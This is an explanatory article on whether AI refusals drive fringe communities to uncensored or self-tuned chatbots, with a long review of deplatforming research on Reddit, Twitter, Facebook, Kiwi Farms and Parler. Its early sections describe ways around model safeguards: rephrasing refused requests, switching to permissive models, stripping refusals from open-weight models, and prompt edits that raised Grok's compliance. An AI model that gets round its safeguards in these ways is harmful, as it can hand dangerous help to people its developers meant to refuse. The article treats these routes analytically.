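# Will restricting aligned AI models push fringe communities to fine-tune their own?

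## What does it mean for a community to be refused by an AI model and build its own?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini decline some requests, and the companies that make them decide which ones. For example, a member of a flat-earth forum might ask one of these assistants for an essay proving that the Earth is flat. If the assistant declines, or replies with the evidence that the Earth is round, the member might look for another model.

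Some people worry that if mainstream assistants keep refusing such requests, fringe communities (groups whose shared beliefs or conduct mainstream platforms often restrict) will train chatbots that reflect their own outlook, and members will get their answers from those instead. The general idea goes back at least to 2022, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expected endless political fights over which biases a model should have, and "as many approaches as there are distinct ideologies on the planet". The programmer Simon Willison reposted the passage.

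The obvious precedent is deplatforming, the removal of a person, community or website from a service it relied on, as when a social network closes a forum or a hosting company drops a site. Some of those removed go to alt-tech platforms such as the social network Gab, which have looser rules and present themselves as alternatives to mainstream services. A refusal by an AI model is a much smaller event than a ban. A flat-earther who is refused keeps their account, friends and followers, and can still get the same assistant's help with other tasks, such as a tax form.

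In arguments about fringe communities, an "aligned" model nearly always means an AI model whose developer has trained it to follow the developer's stated values and limits, including declining some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines alignment more broadly, as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which can be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. By that definition, a chatbot that defends a flat Earth is aligned with flat-earthers.

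### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates explicit non-compliance, such as "I can't help with that", from implicit non-compliance, which the reader has to infer. Omission is subtler still, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) looks for it alongside outright refusals in models' descriptions of political figures. Some refusals have nothing to do with values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) distinguishes requests the model should not comply with from those it cannot, for instance because its training data ended before the event in question. An annoyed user may not see the difference, and asking the model may not help. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warns in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* that models often present explanations of their own behaviour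 as fact, which can mislead users about the real cause.

The flat-earther's case is borderline under this definition. If the member asks for an essay arguing that the Earth is flat and gets one arguing that it isn't, the model has in effect refused. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), who tested eight assistants for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, counted answers that contradicted the request as refusals, but not answers that fulfilled it and added counterarguments. If the member only asks whether the Earth is flat and learns that it isn't, the model has answered the question. heise online's *Model Specs* describes roughly this behaviour in ChatGPT, which tells a user who brings up lizard people and a flat Earth that both are conspiracy narratives. The member may find that just as irritating as a refusal, but it is disagreement, and avoiding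 it would take a different kind of substitute.

### Fringe beliefs, violence and dangerous help

Fringe communities are not necessarily violent, and non-violent ones mostly want an assistant to help them state and spread their beliefs. Developers write separate rules for dangerous technical help. In its published rules for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) bans detailed, actionable steps for making weapons, content that aids extremist agendas promoting violence, and hateful content aimed at protected groups. These are "root" rules, which neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can override. Anthropic has a similar list of hard constraints for Claude, including never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack.

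None of those rules covers flat-Earth claims. They fall under a default in OpenAI's document, which is to rely on evidence for factual questions. The model may point out that a theory has no factual support, but should not condemn it wholesale or try to persuade the user. Unlike the root rules, this default is one that users and developers can change to match their preferred viewpoint, although OpenAI holds ChatGPT to a stricter standard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the general policy as a commitment to intellectual freedom.

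The two distinctions are independent. A Holocaust-denial forum that never plans an attack may still be refused under the rule on hateful content. A violent movement may want a recruitment pamphlet, which is propaganda without technical secrets, or it may want help building a bomb. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. Models also refuse people with no fringe beliefs. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* found that models refused 34% of requests for politically critical material about countries that criminalise criticism of the authorities, against 14% for countries that don't.

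A company that worries about driving flat-earthers away can let its model write the essay they ask for, perhaps with a note on the evidence. It can't do the equivalent for someone who wants explosives. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, drew a similar line when it tested open models. ADL's *The Safety Divide* separates questions that a model should refuse outright from questions it can safely answer while steering the user away from hate. People will disagree about where Holocaust denial belongs, and much of the argument over refusals is about cases like this, which could fall on either side.

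### What a refused user can do

The easiest response is to rephrase the request or give up. Rephrasing works surprisingly often. In tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 accepted every request to set out the arguments for a controversial position, but only 58% of requests for a Facebook post promoting one. OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted 100% and 68%. The tests were run in August and September 2025, sent each prompt once, in English, and covered live public disputes, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, rather than flat-earth theory. But a flat-earther who asks what flat-earthers argue, and turns the answer into a post by hand, may get most of what they want. OpenAI also lets its models translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, even where they would not have written it from scratch.

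A user can also switch to a more permissive commercial assistant, which takes a few minutes and no technical skill. xAI's Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts in the same tests, and Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral's Medium 3.1 accepted 95%. SpeechMap, a volunteer project that tracks how models handle requests for controversial speech, gave Mistral's Large 3 the highest score it had yet recorded, 98.1%. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes a still more permissive option, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to both mainstream models and explicitly uncensored ones.

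The next step is to download a model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter it. The developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it. Other people can remove its tendency to refuse and publish the result as an uncensored model. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, but users who download an uncensored model don't have to remove them.

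Sometimes a community doesn't need to alter a model at all. According to ADL, none of the open models in its sample refused a prompt built on an old antisemitic conspiracy trope, and a request for Holocaust-denial material produced harmful content 14% of the time. ADL detected refusals and harmful content largely by keyword, so the exact rates may be imprecise, but unaltered open models clearly do answer some of these requests.

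Finally, the user can turn to a community-tuned model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Developers ordinarily use it for tasks such as adapting a model to a minority language or to legal drafting. A flat-earth forum could use it to train a model on its own posts, books and stock answers until the model argued for a flat Earth without being asked to. Somebody would have to collect the texts, run the training and keep the model available, but most members would only use it.

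Uncensored models differ from community-tuned ones, though people often confuse them. Uncensoring, as 10a Labs uses the word, targets refusal behaviour and adds no ideology. An uncensored model will write a flat-earth essay on request, but if asked what shape the Earth is, it should still answer that it is round, because nobody has changed what it learned. That suits someone who wants a task done, but not someone who wants a chatbot that agrees with them. Eric Hartford, who makes the widely used Dolphin models, treats the two as stages of one project in *Uncensored Models*. He writes that "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model" and argues for "composable alignment", which means first making a base model that doesn't refuse, then letting each group add its own values. In practice the stages overlap a little. Hartford's method removed "biased answers" as well as refusals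 from the training examples, and a reader commented that deciding which answers are biased introduces a bias of one's own.

### The persona option

A fifth possibility is cheaper than fine-tuning and easy to mistake for it. Whoever runs a chatbot can start every conversation with written instructions, called a system prompt, that tell the model what character to play and what views to express. A community could rent access to a commercial model, instruct it to speak as a convinced flat-earther, and put the forum's logo on the page, all without changing the model's weights.

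Instructions alone can greatly change how a model responds. When SpeechMap found that a new version of xAI's Grok 4 Fast was refusing more requests than the company's earlier models, xAI edited the system prompt. Compliance on SpeechMap's test rose from 77.5% to 94.1% for the version that reasons before answering, and from 77.9% to 97.9% for the version that doesn't. A person chatting with an ideological bot, such as the social network Gab's Gab AI, can't tell from its replies alone whether its politics come from instructions or training.

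A company that hosts a model can apply unchangeable rules to a persona running on its servers, and can cut the persona off if it objects to it. Nobody can do that to a fine-tuned model running on a community member's own computer. But a persona can also run on a downloaded uncensored model, where it is equally hard to remove. A community that wants its own chatbot, with its own views and beyond anyone's reach, may therefore not need to fine-tune one.

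### The chain of claims

The prediction that restrictions will push fringe communities to fine-tune their own models sounds like a single claim. It is really five:

1. Members of the community meet refusals on things they care about.
2. Those refusals cause some of them to leave the mainstream assistant.
3. The leavers choose a community model over the other options.
4. That model is good enough to keep them.
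5. Using it changes what they believe, or what they are able to do.

Each link needs its own evidence, since evidence for one does little to support the next. The first could be tested by running community members' real requests through the assistants they use. The closest existing tests cover broader political topics, where refusals were falling. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that between February 2024 and late summer 2025, the share of prompts accepted rose from 36% to 73% for Anthropic and from 46% to 91% for Google, though the set of prompts also grew. If that trend extends to fringe topics, the first link is getting weaker each year.

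Causation in the second link is hard to show because people have other reasons for running their own models, such as privacy, cost, curiosity, or a dislike of large companies. Hartford argues partly that a computer should do what its owner wants. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told the US broadcaster NPR that a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable creates a "stifling intellectual climate". He is complaining about refusals, but a toolmaker's view is little evidence of what motivates the members of a forum. A community might have built its own chatbot even without refusals, so the chatbot's existence doesn't show that refusals caused it.

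The third link requires a community to choose building its own model over every easier option. Downloading an uncensored model is one of those options, so evidence that people do this doesn't support the link. The fourth link concerns quality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading closed models were less than a year ahead of leading open ones, but a forum volunteer will probably be tuning a model small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The last link combines two outcomes, firmer beliefs and new abilities, that need different studies. A flat-earth bot might make its users more certain without giving them new abilities, whereas an uncensored model might help someone build a weapon without changing their politics. Any study of beliefs also has to account for self-selection, because the people who move to a community's chatbot may already have been the community's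 most committed members.

The number of people left can shrink quickly over a chain like this. As an invented example, suppose half of a 1,000-person forum meet a refusal that bothers them, a tenth of those leave, a fifth of the leavers pick the community's own model, and half of those keep using it, which leaves five people. Different guesses would give a very different total, and even five people can matter if one of them is dangerous.

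The arithmetic also covers only users, not the people who build models. One capable, motivated member can build a model for the whole forum, whether or not many others have been refused. So a community may well build its own chatbot even if hardly any members have left a mainstream assistant, and the chatbot may then go largely unused.

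## What happened when two banned Reddit communities built their own sites?

Some fringe communities have already built their own websites to replace a mainstream service. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) followed two communities from Reddit, a site of thousands of topic forums called subreddits, to their own standalone sites. These moves are the closest well-measured precedent for a community building its own chatbot, because somebody had to set up and run the replacement and members had to decide whether to use it.

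Both communities shrank sharply. The people who moved posted more than the average member had on Reddit, mainly because they had already been the heaviest posters there. In one community, the people who moved also used more toxic language than they had on Reddit.

### The two communities

r/The_Donald was a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, started in 2015. Reddit quarantined it in 2019, which put a warning screen in front of it, and on 26 February 2020 restricted posting there. The replacement, thedonald.win, already existed by then. Squire (2023), in *Bad Gateway*, a report for ADL on extremist websites, dates it to November 2019, so the community had started building after the quarantine and more than three months before the restriction. Reddit's formal ban came only in June 2020, in what Mother Jones reported as a wave of over 2,000 bans. By that time thedonald.win regularly ranked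 among the 10,000 most popular websites on one index, though a second index put it only in the top 300,000. Squire thinks Reddit's many warnings gave the community time to regroup.

r/Incels was a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe that their looks shut them out of sexual relationships and who mostly blame women for it. Brace, in *The incelosphere and incel violence a worsening problem*, describes a worldview with attractive men and women at the top, average-looking "normies" in the middle and incels permanently at the bottom. Reddit banned the forum on 7 November 2017, and members moved to a new site, incels.co.

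In both cases the subreddit's volunteer moderators endorsed the new site, and r/The_Donald advertised its replacement for as long as it could.

### How the study measured the change

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected posts from 120 days before and 120 days after Reddit acted. For r/The_Donald, they counted from the February restriction rather than the June ban because that was when people moved. The data included about 3 million comments in 260,000 threads from the subreddits, over 2.5 million posts from thedonald.win and over 400,000 from incels.co, for a total of more than 6 million.

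Comparing the two averages would be misleading, because a forum that was already growing or shrinking would show a difference without any ban. The researchers used a regression discontinuity instead. They fitted a straight line to the days before Reddit acted, then let the line jump and change its slope on the day itself. The jump is the estimate of the immediate effect. In symbols:

yₜ = α₀ + β₀t + αiₜ + βiₜt

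yₜ is the quantity counted on day t, such as posts. t runs from −120 to +120, with 0 as the day Reddit acted, and iₜ is 0 up to that day and 1 afterwards. α₀ is the old trend's level at day 0, and β₀ is its daily change. α is the jump, and β is the change in slope.

The fitted trend for r/The_Donald had reached 7,593 daily active users and was rising by 4 a day. It then dropped by 4,774, to about 2,800, and afterwards rose by about 18 a day, 13.7 more than before.

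The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of day 0 because the move caused unusual bursts of activity. For example, anyone who picked a new username on the new site looked like a newcomer. Leaving out 7 or 21 days instead gave largely the same results.

To follow individuals, they also looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, ignoring capitalization. This produced 8,651 matches for r/The_Donald, about 20% of thedonald.win's users, and 286 for r/Incels, about 13% of incels.co's users. Some matches may be different people with the same name, but most are probably right because thedonald.win let members reserve their Reddit usernames.

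### Fewer people, and more posts from each

Daily posts fell by about 14,400 in the r/The_Donald community, or 55% of the mean before the restriction. In the r/Incels community, they fell by about 2,650, or 73% of the earlier mean. Daily active users fell by 65% of the earlier mean for r/The_Donald and 116% for r/Incels.

The fall in active users is 116% because it is measured against an average over earlier months, when r/Incels was growing quickly. The forum averaged roughly 670 active users a day over that period, but the trend had reached 960 by the day of the ban. The drop of 777 users is larger than the earlier average, but it is about 81% of the level at the time of the ban. The fall in newcomers also exceeds 100% for the same reason.

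Measured against the level on the eve of Reddit's action, the two communities look more alike than the headline percentages suggest, since each lost about 55% of its daily posts. Putting day 0 and day 120 into the fitted equations gives these approximate daily levels:

| | Just before | Just after | Day 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald: posts | 26,650 | 12,200 | 27,800 |
| r/The_Donald: active users | 7,600 | 2,800 | 4,900 |
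| r/The_Donald: newcomers | 215 | 137 | 137 |
| r/Incels: posts | 4,840 | 2,200 | 4,700 |
| r/Incels: active users | 960 | 183 | 290 |
| r/Incels: newcomers | 225 | 10 | 10 |

As the last column shows, by the end of the four months the fitted lines put total posting in both communities back near its old level, with far fewer people posting. The 55% and 73% figures measure the drop at the time of the move and don't show a lasting cut in output.

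For r/The_Donald, much of that recovery may have had nothing to do with the new site. Posts and active users both rose sharply when police killed George Floyd on 25 May 2020 and protests followed, during the last month of the study. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left out everything after 24 May, the upward change in slope disappeared. r/Incels had no such event. Its daily posts seem to have started much lower on the new site and then grown at about the old rate, reaching 4,700 by day 120. If the old trend had continued, there would have been about 7,200. A straight line describes four months on a new forum only roughly, so the exact endpoints deserve little weight.

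The number of newcomers recovered least. incels.co attracted almost none by this measure, and thedonald.win attracted about a third fewer than the subreddit had. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the losses to leaving Reddit, where people browsing other forums could easily come across these two. People don't come across a standalone site in the same way. They conclude that a platform that is going to ban a community should do it early, before the community has recruited the members it will take along.

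### Why posts per user went up

On an average day, each active r/The_Donald user wrote about 1.1 more posts than before, a rise of 31%. For r/Incels, the rise was 7.4 posts, or 123%. These increases could be alarming, because users may have become more involved out of anger at the ban or because the new site gave them a place to encourage each other.

The alternative explanation is self-selection, meaning the people who moved already differed from those who didn't. Suppose a forum has ten members. One writes 20 posts a day and the other nine write one each, so the average is 2.9. If only the heavy poster moves to the new site and cuts down to 12 posts a day, the average rises to 12 even though nobody is posting more.

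The researchers checked this by matching usernames across the sites and found that it was mostly self-selection. In the 120 days before the move, the average r/The_Donald user wrote 37 posts, while those who later appeared on thedonald.win under the same name averaged 127. For r/Incels, the average user wrote 20 posts and the matched users averaged 320.

After moving, these people posted less. *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Horta Ribeiro, 2024), a doctoral thesis that reproduces the study as a chapter, reports the change as the base-2 logarithm of each matched user's posts after the move divided by their posts before. The average was −0.81 for r/The_Donald and −0.53 for r/Incels, which means a typical matched user wrote about 43% and 31% fewer posts, respectively. The r/Incels figure is uncertain because, with only 286 people, its confidence interval runs from a fall of about half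 to a fall of a few per cent.

The researchers then split the matched users into quarters by how much they had posted on Reddit. The table gives their posts after the move as a multiple of their posts before.

| Activity on Reddit | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Second quarter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Third quarter | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Most active quarter | 0.25 | 0.3 |

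In the r/The_Donald group, the top quarter of users had each written more than 100 posts in the 120 days before the move, and the bottom quarter fewer than seven. The most active users cut back the most afterward, which Horta Ribeiro takes as evidence against the fear that the move "ignited" a dedicated core.

Some of this pattern would probably appear without any ban, though. People selected for an unusually busy few months tend to be less active in the next few, and people selected for a quiet spell tend to become more active. Users also had to post at least once on the new site to be matched, so someone who wrote a single post on Reddit could only stay level or go up. The doubling in the bottom quarter is therefore weak evidence about whether moving makes casual members more active. The overall decline is better evidence of the effect of moving, because it doesn't depend on sorting people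 by their past activity.

The matched users are also a minority, and people who changed their names might have behaved differently. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reply that this would overturn the result only if people who changed names became more active while those who kept them became less active, which they think is unlikely. That does seem unlikely, but it is possible, because someone who wants to be more outrageous on the new site has a reason to pick a new name.

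### Did the language become more extreme?

To study content, the researchers first listed words for each community's objects of fixation, the people and causes that preoccupied it. They took the 250 words most over-represented in each forum compared with Reddit as a whole, and three researchers agreed on which to keep. The r/The_Donald list includes "antifa", "socialism" and "democrats", while the r/Incels list includes "women", "feminism" and "normies".

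Next they used Perspective, a Google tool that gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. The version they chose estimates how likely a post is to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, and Google trained it not to penalise harmless swearing. They counted a post as toxic if it scored above 0.8, and measured what share of the posts containing at least one fixation word were toxic. They also counted hostile words, words for negative emotions, and the pronouns "we" and "they", which some researchers treat as signs of how strongly a group separates itself from outsiders. They ran the same regression as before, but added a term for typical post length because people wrote posts of different lengths on the new sites.

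In the r/The_Donald community, the toxic share rose by 0.9 percentage points from a mean of about 2%, a 42% increase. Even after the rise, about 97 of every 100 posts about the community's enemies fell below the toxicity threshold. The share then trended down. At the fitted pace, the increase would have taken about five months to disappear, longer than the study lasted, and the researchers warn that the share may instead have settled at a new, higher level.

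Other measures for the same community moved in different directions. Fixation words became 44% less common straight after the move, then gradually became more common again. Use of "we" rose by a third before declining, and use of "they" fell by 18% before rising. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that members may have first talked about themselves and their new home, and later returned to their opponents. The George Floyd protests could have distorted these results too, but the changes were still there when the researchers cut the data off on 24 May.

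r/Incels mostly didn't change. It started from a much higher level of toxicity, and the researchers found no significant shift after the ban in toxicity, hostility, negative emotion or either pronoun. Fixation words became 21% less common and then began to return. So of two communities that went through much the same process, one became more toxic and one did not, and two cases can't tell anyone which is the normal result.

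### The same people, before and after

Self-selection explained most of the apparent change in activity, but it doesn't explain the rise in toxicity on thedonald.win. Among matched r/The_Donald users, the toxic share of a person's posts rose by about 32% on average, hostile words and negative emotion by 8% each, use of "we" by 20% and use of "they" by 8%. When the researchers reran the regression on matched users alone, they found that toxicity jumped by 0.7 percentage points, with no significant decline afterwards.

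The individual results for r/Incels are harder to interpret. Toxicity and hostile words each rose by 10%, but only the rise in hostile words was statistically significant. Yet in the regression restricted to the matched users, toxicity, hostility and negative emotion all dropped at the time of the ban, and then hostility and negative emotion rose. With 286 people, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from any of these results.

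The 32% figure is also limited to people who made at least one toxic post before the move and at least one after, because a ratio can't be calculated for someone with none in one of the two periods. It therefore excludes members who became toxic for the first time after the move and those who stopped.

It is also unclear whether these people became more extreme or only wrote more crudely. Reddit could remove abusive posts and ban users on its own site, but not on thedonald.win, so someone who had been holding back could now express the same opinion more crudely. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the rise in toxicity to the loss of Reddit's moderation, although they also write that matched users "seem to have become more radical". The data are compatible with both explanations, because a toxicity score measures how people write and is only indirect evidence of what they believe. The researchers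 also don't claim to know whether having fewer but more toxic posts is better overall, which depends on how the number of posts and their toxicity each relate to harm offline.

### Members who went elsewhere, and the years afterwards

The study tracked only one destination for each community, so users missing from its count may still have been active elsewhere. After Reddit banned r/Incels, an older subreddit called r/Braincels reportedly became popular, until Reddit banned that too. Some of the 777 missing daily users may have been on another subreddit. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) found that after Reddit later banned r/Braincels and a similar men's forum, more of their users arrived at a recovery forum, though only a few did so.

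Both communities also had leaders who chose a site and told everyone to go there. A community without such leaders might scatter across several services, and the study can't show what would happen then. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises later work on other subreddits, which suggests that the effects of such measures vary between communities.

The owner of thedonald.win shut it down after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and some of its users moved again, to Patriots.win, which had a different administrator. Squire found that this second move caused only a small dip in the site's ranking, and that the ranking recovered within six months. She counted about 157,000 usernames across the two sites, against more than 700,000 subscribers to the old subreddit, and concluded that the audience was about 20% of its former size. The comparison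 is loose because a Reddit subscriber may never have posted and one person can hold several usernames, but it suggests that most of the lost audience never came back.

Baele, Brace and Ging (2023), in *A Diachronic Cross-Platforms Analysis of Violent Extremist Language*, measured how often violent and dehumanising words appeared in 11.7 million posts from 33 incel spaces between 2013 and 2022. The highest rates were on Incels.is, a later address of the forum that replaced r/Incels. The language on r/Incels was already getting more violent before Reddit closed it, so the later rise may only continue that trend rather than result from the ban.

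The replacement forum also came to depend on a small number of people. *The Incelosphere*, a report by the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate, says the largest incel forum had 17,000 members, 406 of whom wrote 74.6% of the posts. It also reports 2.6 million visits a month, so many people evidently read without posting. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues counted only people who posted, so their figures would not include such readers.

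Their measures also miss some kinds of harm. Just Security's *The Absence of “The Donald”* documents users of thedonald.win planning caravan routes to Washington for 6 January 2021 and offering to pay for others to travel. A post offering someone money for the trip need not contain any rude words, so a toxicity classifier would probably rate it harmless.

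## Do bans usually shrink an audience?

Most studies find that far fewer people pay attention to a person or group after a mainstream platform bans them, as happened with the two Reddit communities. Bans work less well against a website that people already visit on purpose. One extremist forum lost about half its activity when several technology companies cut it off, but it came back online. When the fringe social network Parler went down, its users spent their time on similar sites instead.

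### 101 banned influencers

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examines 165 bans that Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube imposed on 101 influencers between 2016 and 2021. The team searched Reddit for post titles announcing a ban, then confirmed each one in news reports. Earlier studies had mostly counted posts on one or two platforms, which misses followers who go somewhere else. This team instead counted Google searches for each influencer and views of their Wikipedia page, since people can do both wherever the influencer has gone.

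Attention to an influencer can fade for many reasons, so a drop after a ban is weak evidence by itself that the ban caused it. The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the banned group. Their comparison group was influencers whom platforms would ban later.

Suppose searches for a banned influencer fall from 1,000 a day to 300, while searches for someone not yet banned fall from 1,000 to 800. The second decline suggests that searches for the banned influencer would have fallen to 800 without the ban. The ban's effect is then the fall from 800 to 300, or 62.5%.

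The full model does this for everyone at once, month by month:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ δₖDᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the natural logarithm of the attention person i received in month t. αᵢ is that person's usual level, λₜ is whatever affected everyone that month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Dᵢₜₖ is 1 if month t is k months after the ban and 0 otherwise. δₖ is the effect k months after the ban, compared with the third month before it. Because Y is a logarithm, e^δ − 1 gives the percentage change. In the example, δ is ln 0.3 − ln 0.8 = −0.98, a change of −62.5%.

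The researchers estimate that after 12 months, bans had reduced attention by 63% on Google (95% confidence interval 46% to 75%) and by 43% on Wikipedia (24% to 57%). The size of the effect is uncertain, but both intervals contain only reductions.

The method assumes that attention to both groups would have followed parallel paths without the ban. The paths were parallel until the month before it, when attention to the people about to be banned jumped, presumably because of whatever provoked the ban. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, since a scandal can only add to later attention. They are probably right in most cases, but a scandal can also make someone lose a job or allies and become less prominent even without a ban.

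A more important limit is that Google searches and Wikipedia views mostly measure the curiosity of the general public. A fan who has bookmarked an influencer's own website doesn't need to Google them or read their Wikipedia page. Attention measured this way could fall by 63% while the committed following stayed the same size.

The best-known influencers lost the most attention. The researchers compared the top third, whose Wikipedia pages averaged about 13,000 daily views a year before the ban, with the rest, whose pages averaged 100. For the top third, the ban reduced Google attention by a further 59% and Wikipedia attention by a further 34%, beyond its effect on the rest.

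They found no significant difference between temporary and permanent bans, and suggest that platforms consider temporary ones. However, the estimate is very imprecise. On Google, the confidence interval ranges from 46% less attention after temporary bans than after permanent ones to 135% more.

### Three influencers on Twitter

Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, looked more closely at three people whom Twitter banned between 2016 and 2018: Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy website Infowars; Milo Yiannopoulos, a British far-right commentator; and Owen Benjamin, an American comedian who promoted antisemitic conspiracy theories. The researchers collected over 49 million tweets in total from the six months before and after each ban.

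Tweets about the three men fell by 92% on average, and the number of people tweeting about them for the first time fell by 90%. To check that these falls weren't part of a general trend on Twitter, the researchers paired each man with a similar account that Twitter hadn't banned, such as the Drudge Report for Jones. The estimated falls were smaller after this comparison, but still large.

| | Tweets about him | Tweets, relative to the paired account | New people tweeting about him, relative to the paired account |
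|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Jones | −87% | −64% | −73% |
| Milo Yiannopoulos | −90% | −81% | −77% |
| Owen Benjamin | −98% | −79% | −65% |

Even these figures probably overstate the loss of audience. Tweets about each man surged just before his ban, many of them from opponents demanding that Twitter remove him, and those demands stopped once it did. Users also can't reply to a banned account, and tweets mentioning Jones's username dropped from about 520 a day to 3.

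The researchers also counted every tweet, on any subject, from supporters who had tweeted about one of the men at least ten times before his ban. After the bans, the median Jones supporter and the median Yiannopoulos supporter each tweeted about 10% less, and the median Benjamin supporter tweeted 19% less. But individuals varied widely. Of 2,935 Jones supporters, 1,234 tweeted significantly less and 934 significantly more.

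All of this happened on Twitter, and people could still follow the three men elsewhere. Jones and Yiannopoulos moved to Gab, and Jones asked his supporters to come to Infowars, so a 92% fall in tweets about someone doesn't mean he lost 92% of his audience. The study of 101 influencers is better evidence of audience loss because it didn't depend on any one social network, and it found a smaller fall.

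### Hate groups on Facebook

Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, studied six occasions on which Facebook removed several hundred core members of a hate organisation at once. Both worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and could see what people viewed as well as what they posted, which outside researchers rarely can. They followed 26,359 people who had seen or engaged with the removed members' posts in the month before the removal, and compared them with the audiences of organisations that Facebook hadn't yet acted against.

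On average, these people viewed about a tenth less hateful content per day, a drop of nearly half a piece from 4.9 pieces. The decline remained when the researchers excluded posts by the removed members, so it didn't happen only because those posts were gone.

The average combines two opposite reactions. People who had viewed the least of the organisation's content before the removals went on to view and post a smaller amount of hateful material. The quarter who had viewed the most responded at first by viewing and posting more of it and engaging more with other followers. Within two months, however, this group was also viewing and posting less than it would have without the removals.

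Thomas and Wahedi could only observe activity on Facebook. They argue that the backlash suggests followers had nowhere else to go, because people who could easily reach the organisation elsewhere would have become less active on Facebook straight away. This isn't very convincing, since someone can complain on Facebook and follow the same group on Telegram in the same evening, and part of the later decline could come from people settling in on other platforms. The longer version of the study also covers only 73 days.

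### The attempt to take Kiwi Farms offline

Kiwi Farms is a forum known for harassing people, including transgender and autistic people. In August 2022 a member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to get technology companies to drop the forum. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes the companies' response as probably the most extensive industry effort of its kind.

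On 3 September Cloudflare, which had protected Kiwi Farms from attacks that flood a site with traffic, withdrew its service. A Russian competitor took over and withdrew two days later. Other providers followed, and several of the world's largest internet carriers blocked the forum's traffic. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another week in October.

The publicity at first helped the forum. Google searches for it rose sevenfold after Cloudflare's decision, and visits rose by about half. While the site was down, members talked on its Telegram channels. At times the forum and those channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Once the site was back, discussion returned to it and Telegram activity gradually declined. The forum's main rival, Lolcow Farm, did not become measurably more active.

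By the end of 2022 the forum was running steadily with about half its earlier posts, active users and visits. Vu and colleagues call the campaign a failure if its aim was to close the forum, but a drop of about half is still a substantial reduction in audience.

They also report that 87% of casual users left, but only half of core users did. Core users were the most active 9% and had written about 80% of the posts. These figures exaggerate the effect of the campaign. The two groups include all 57,589 people who had posted since the forum's records begin in 2013, and anyone who didn't post after 3 September 2022 counts as having left, even if they lost interest years earlier. Casual users are also more likely to stop posting anyway, so some of the gap is ordinary turnover. The fall in daily activity is a safer measure. Most of that fall came from people leaving, since the core users who stayed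 still wrote about 3 posts a day each, compared with 3.5 before.

The forum survived largely because its owner kept working on it after the campaigners had moved on. He transferred it to a hosting company he had founded and built his own protection against attacks. Tweets supporting the campaign fell from nearly 900 a day at their peak to fewer than 100 within a few weeks. Further disruption followed, and between May and July 2023 the forum moved mainly to the dark web, which people can reach only with special software.

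### The Parler shutdown

Parler was a social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right, with around 2.3 million daily users. Amazon stopped hosting it on 11 January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and the site stayed down until 25 February. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from Nielsen, which pays people to let it track what they do online. The data covered the sites people visited, even if they never posted.

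They again used difference-in-differences, comparing people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with similar people who had used other fringe networks but spent little or no time on Parler. During the shutdown, the chance that a Parler user would visit Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 on phones. (It didn't fall to zero because some people kept trying to reach the site.) But the chance that they would visit another fringe network, such as Gab, Rumble or Telegram, rose by 10.9 points on computers and 15.9 on phones. Across all fringe networks, including Parler, the net change was small and not statistically significant.

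The study had 135 Parler users on computers and 209 on phones, so it could have missed a modest decline. It also covered less than seven weeks, in an unusually tense period of American politics. Even so, it found no sign of the large declines seen in the other studies.

### What separates success from failure?

In *Bad Gateway*, the 2023 ADL report that also covers thedonald.win, Squire examines why some extremist websites recover from losing a service and others don't. She tracked four cases using two daily rankings of the million most popular websites. She concludes that companies have the most effect when they act persistently and with little warning, and when the lost service is expensive to replace.

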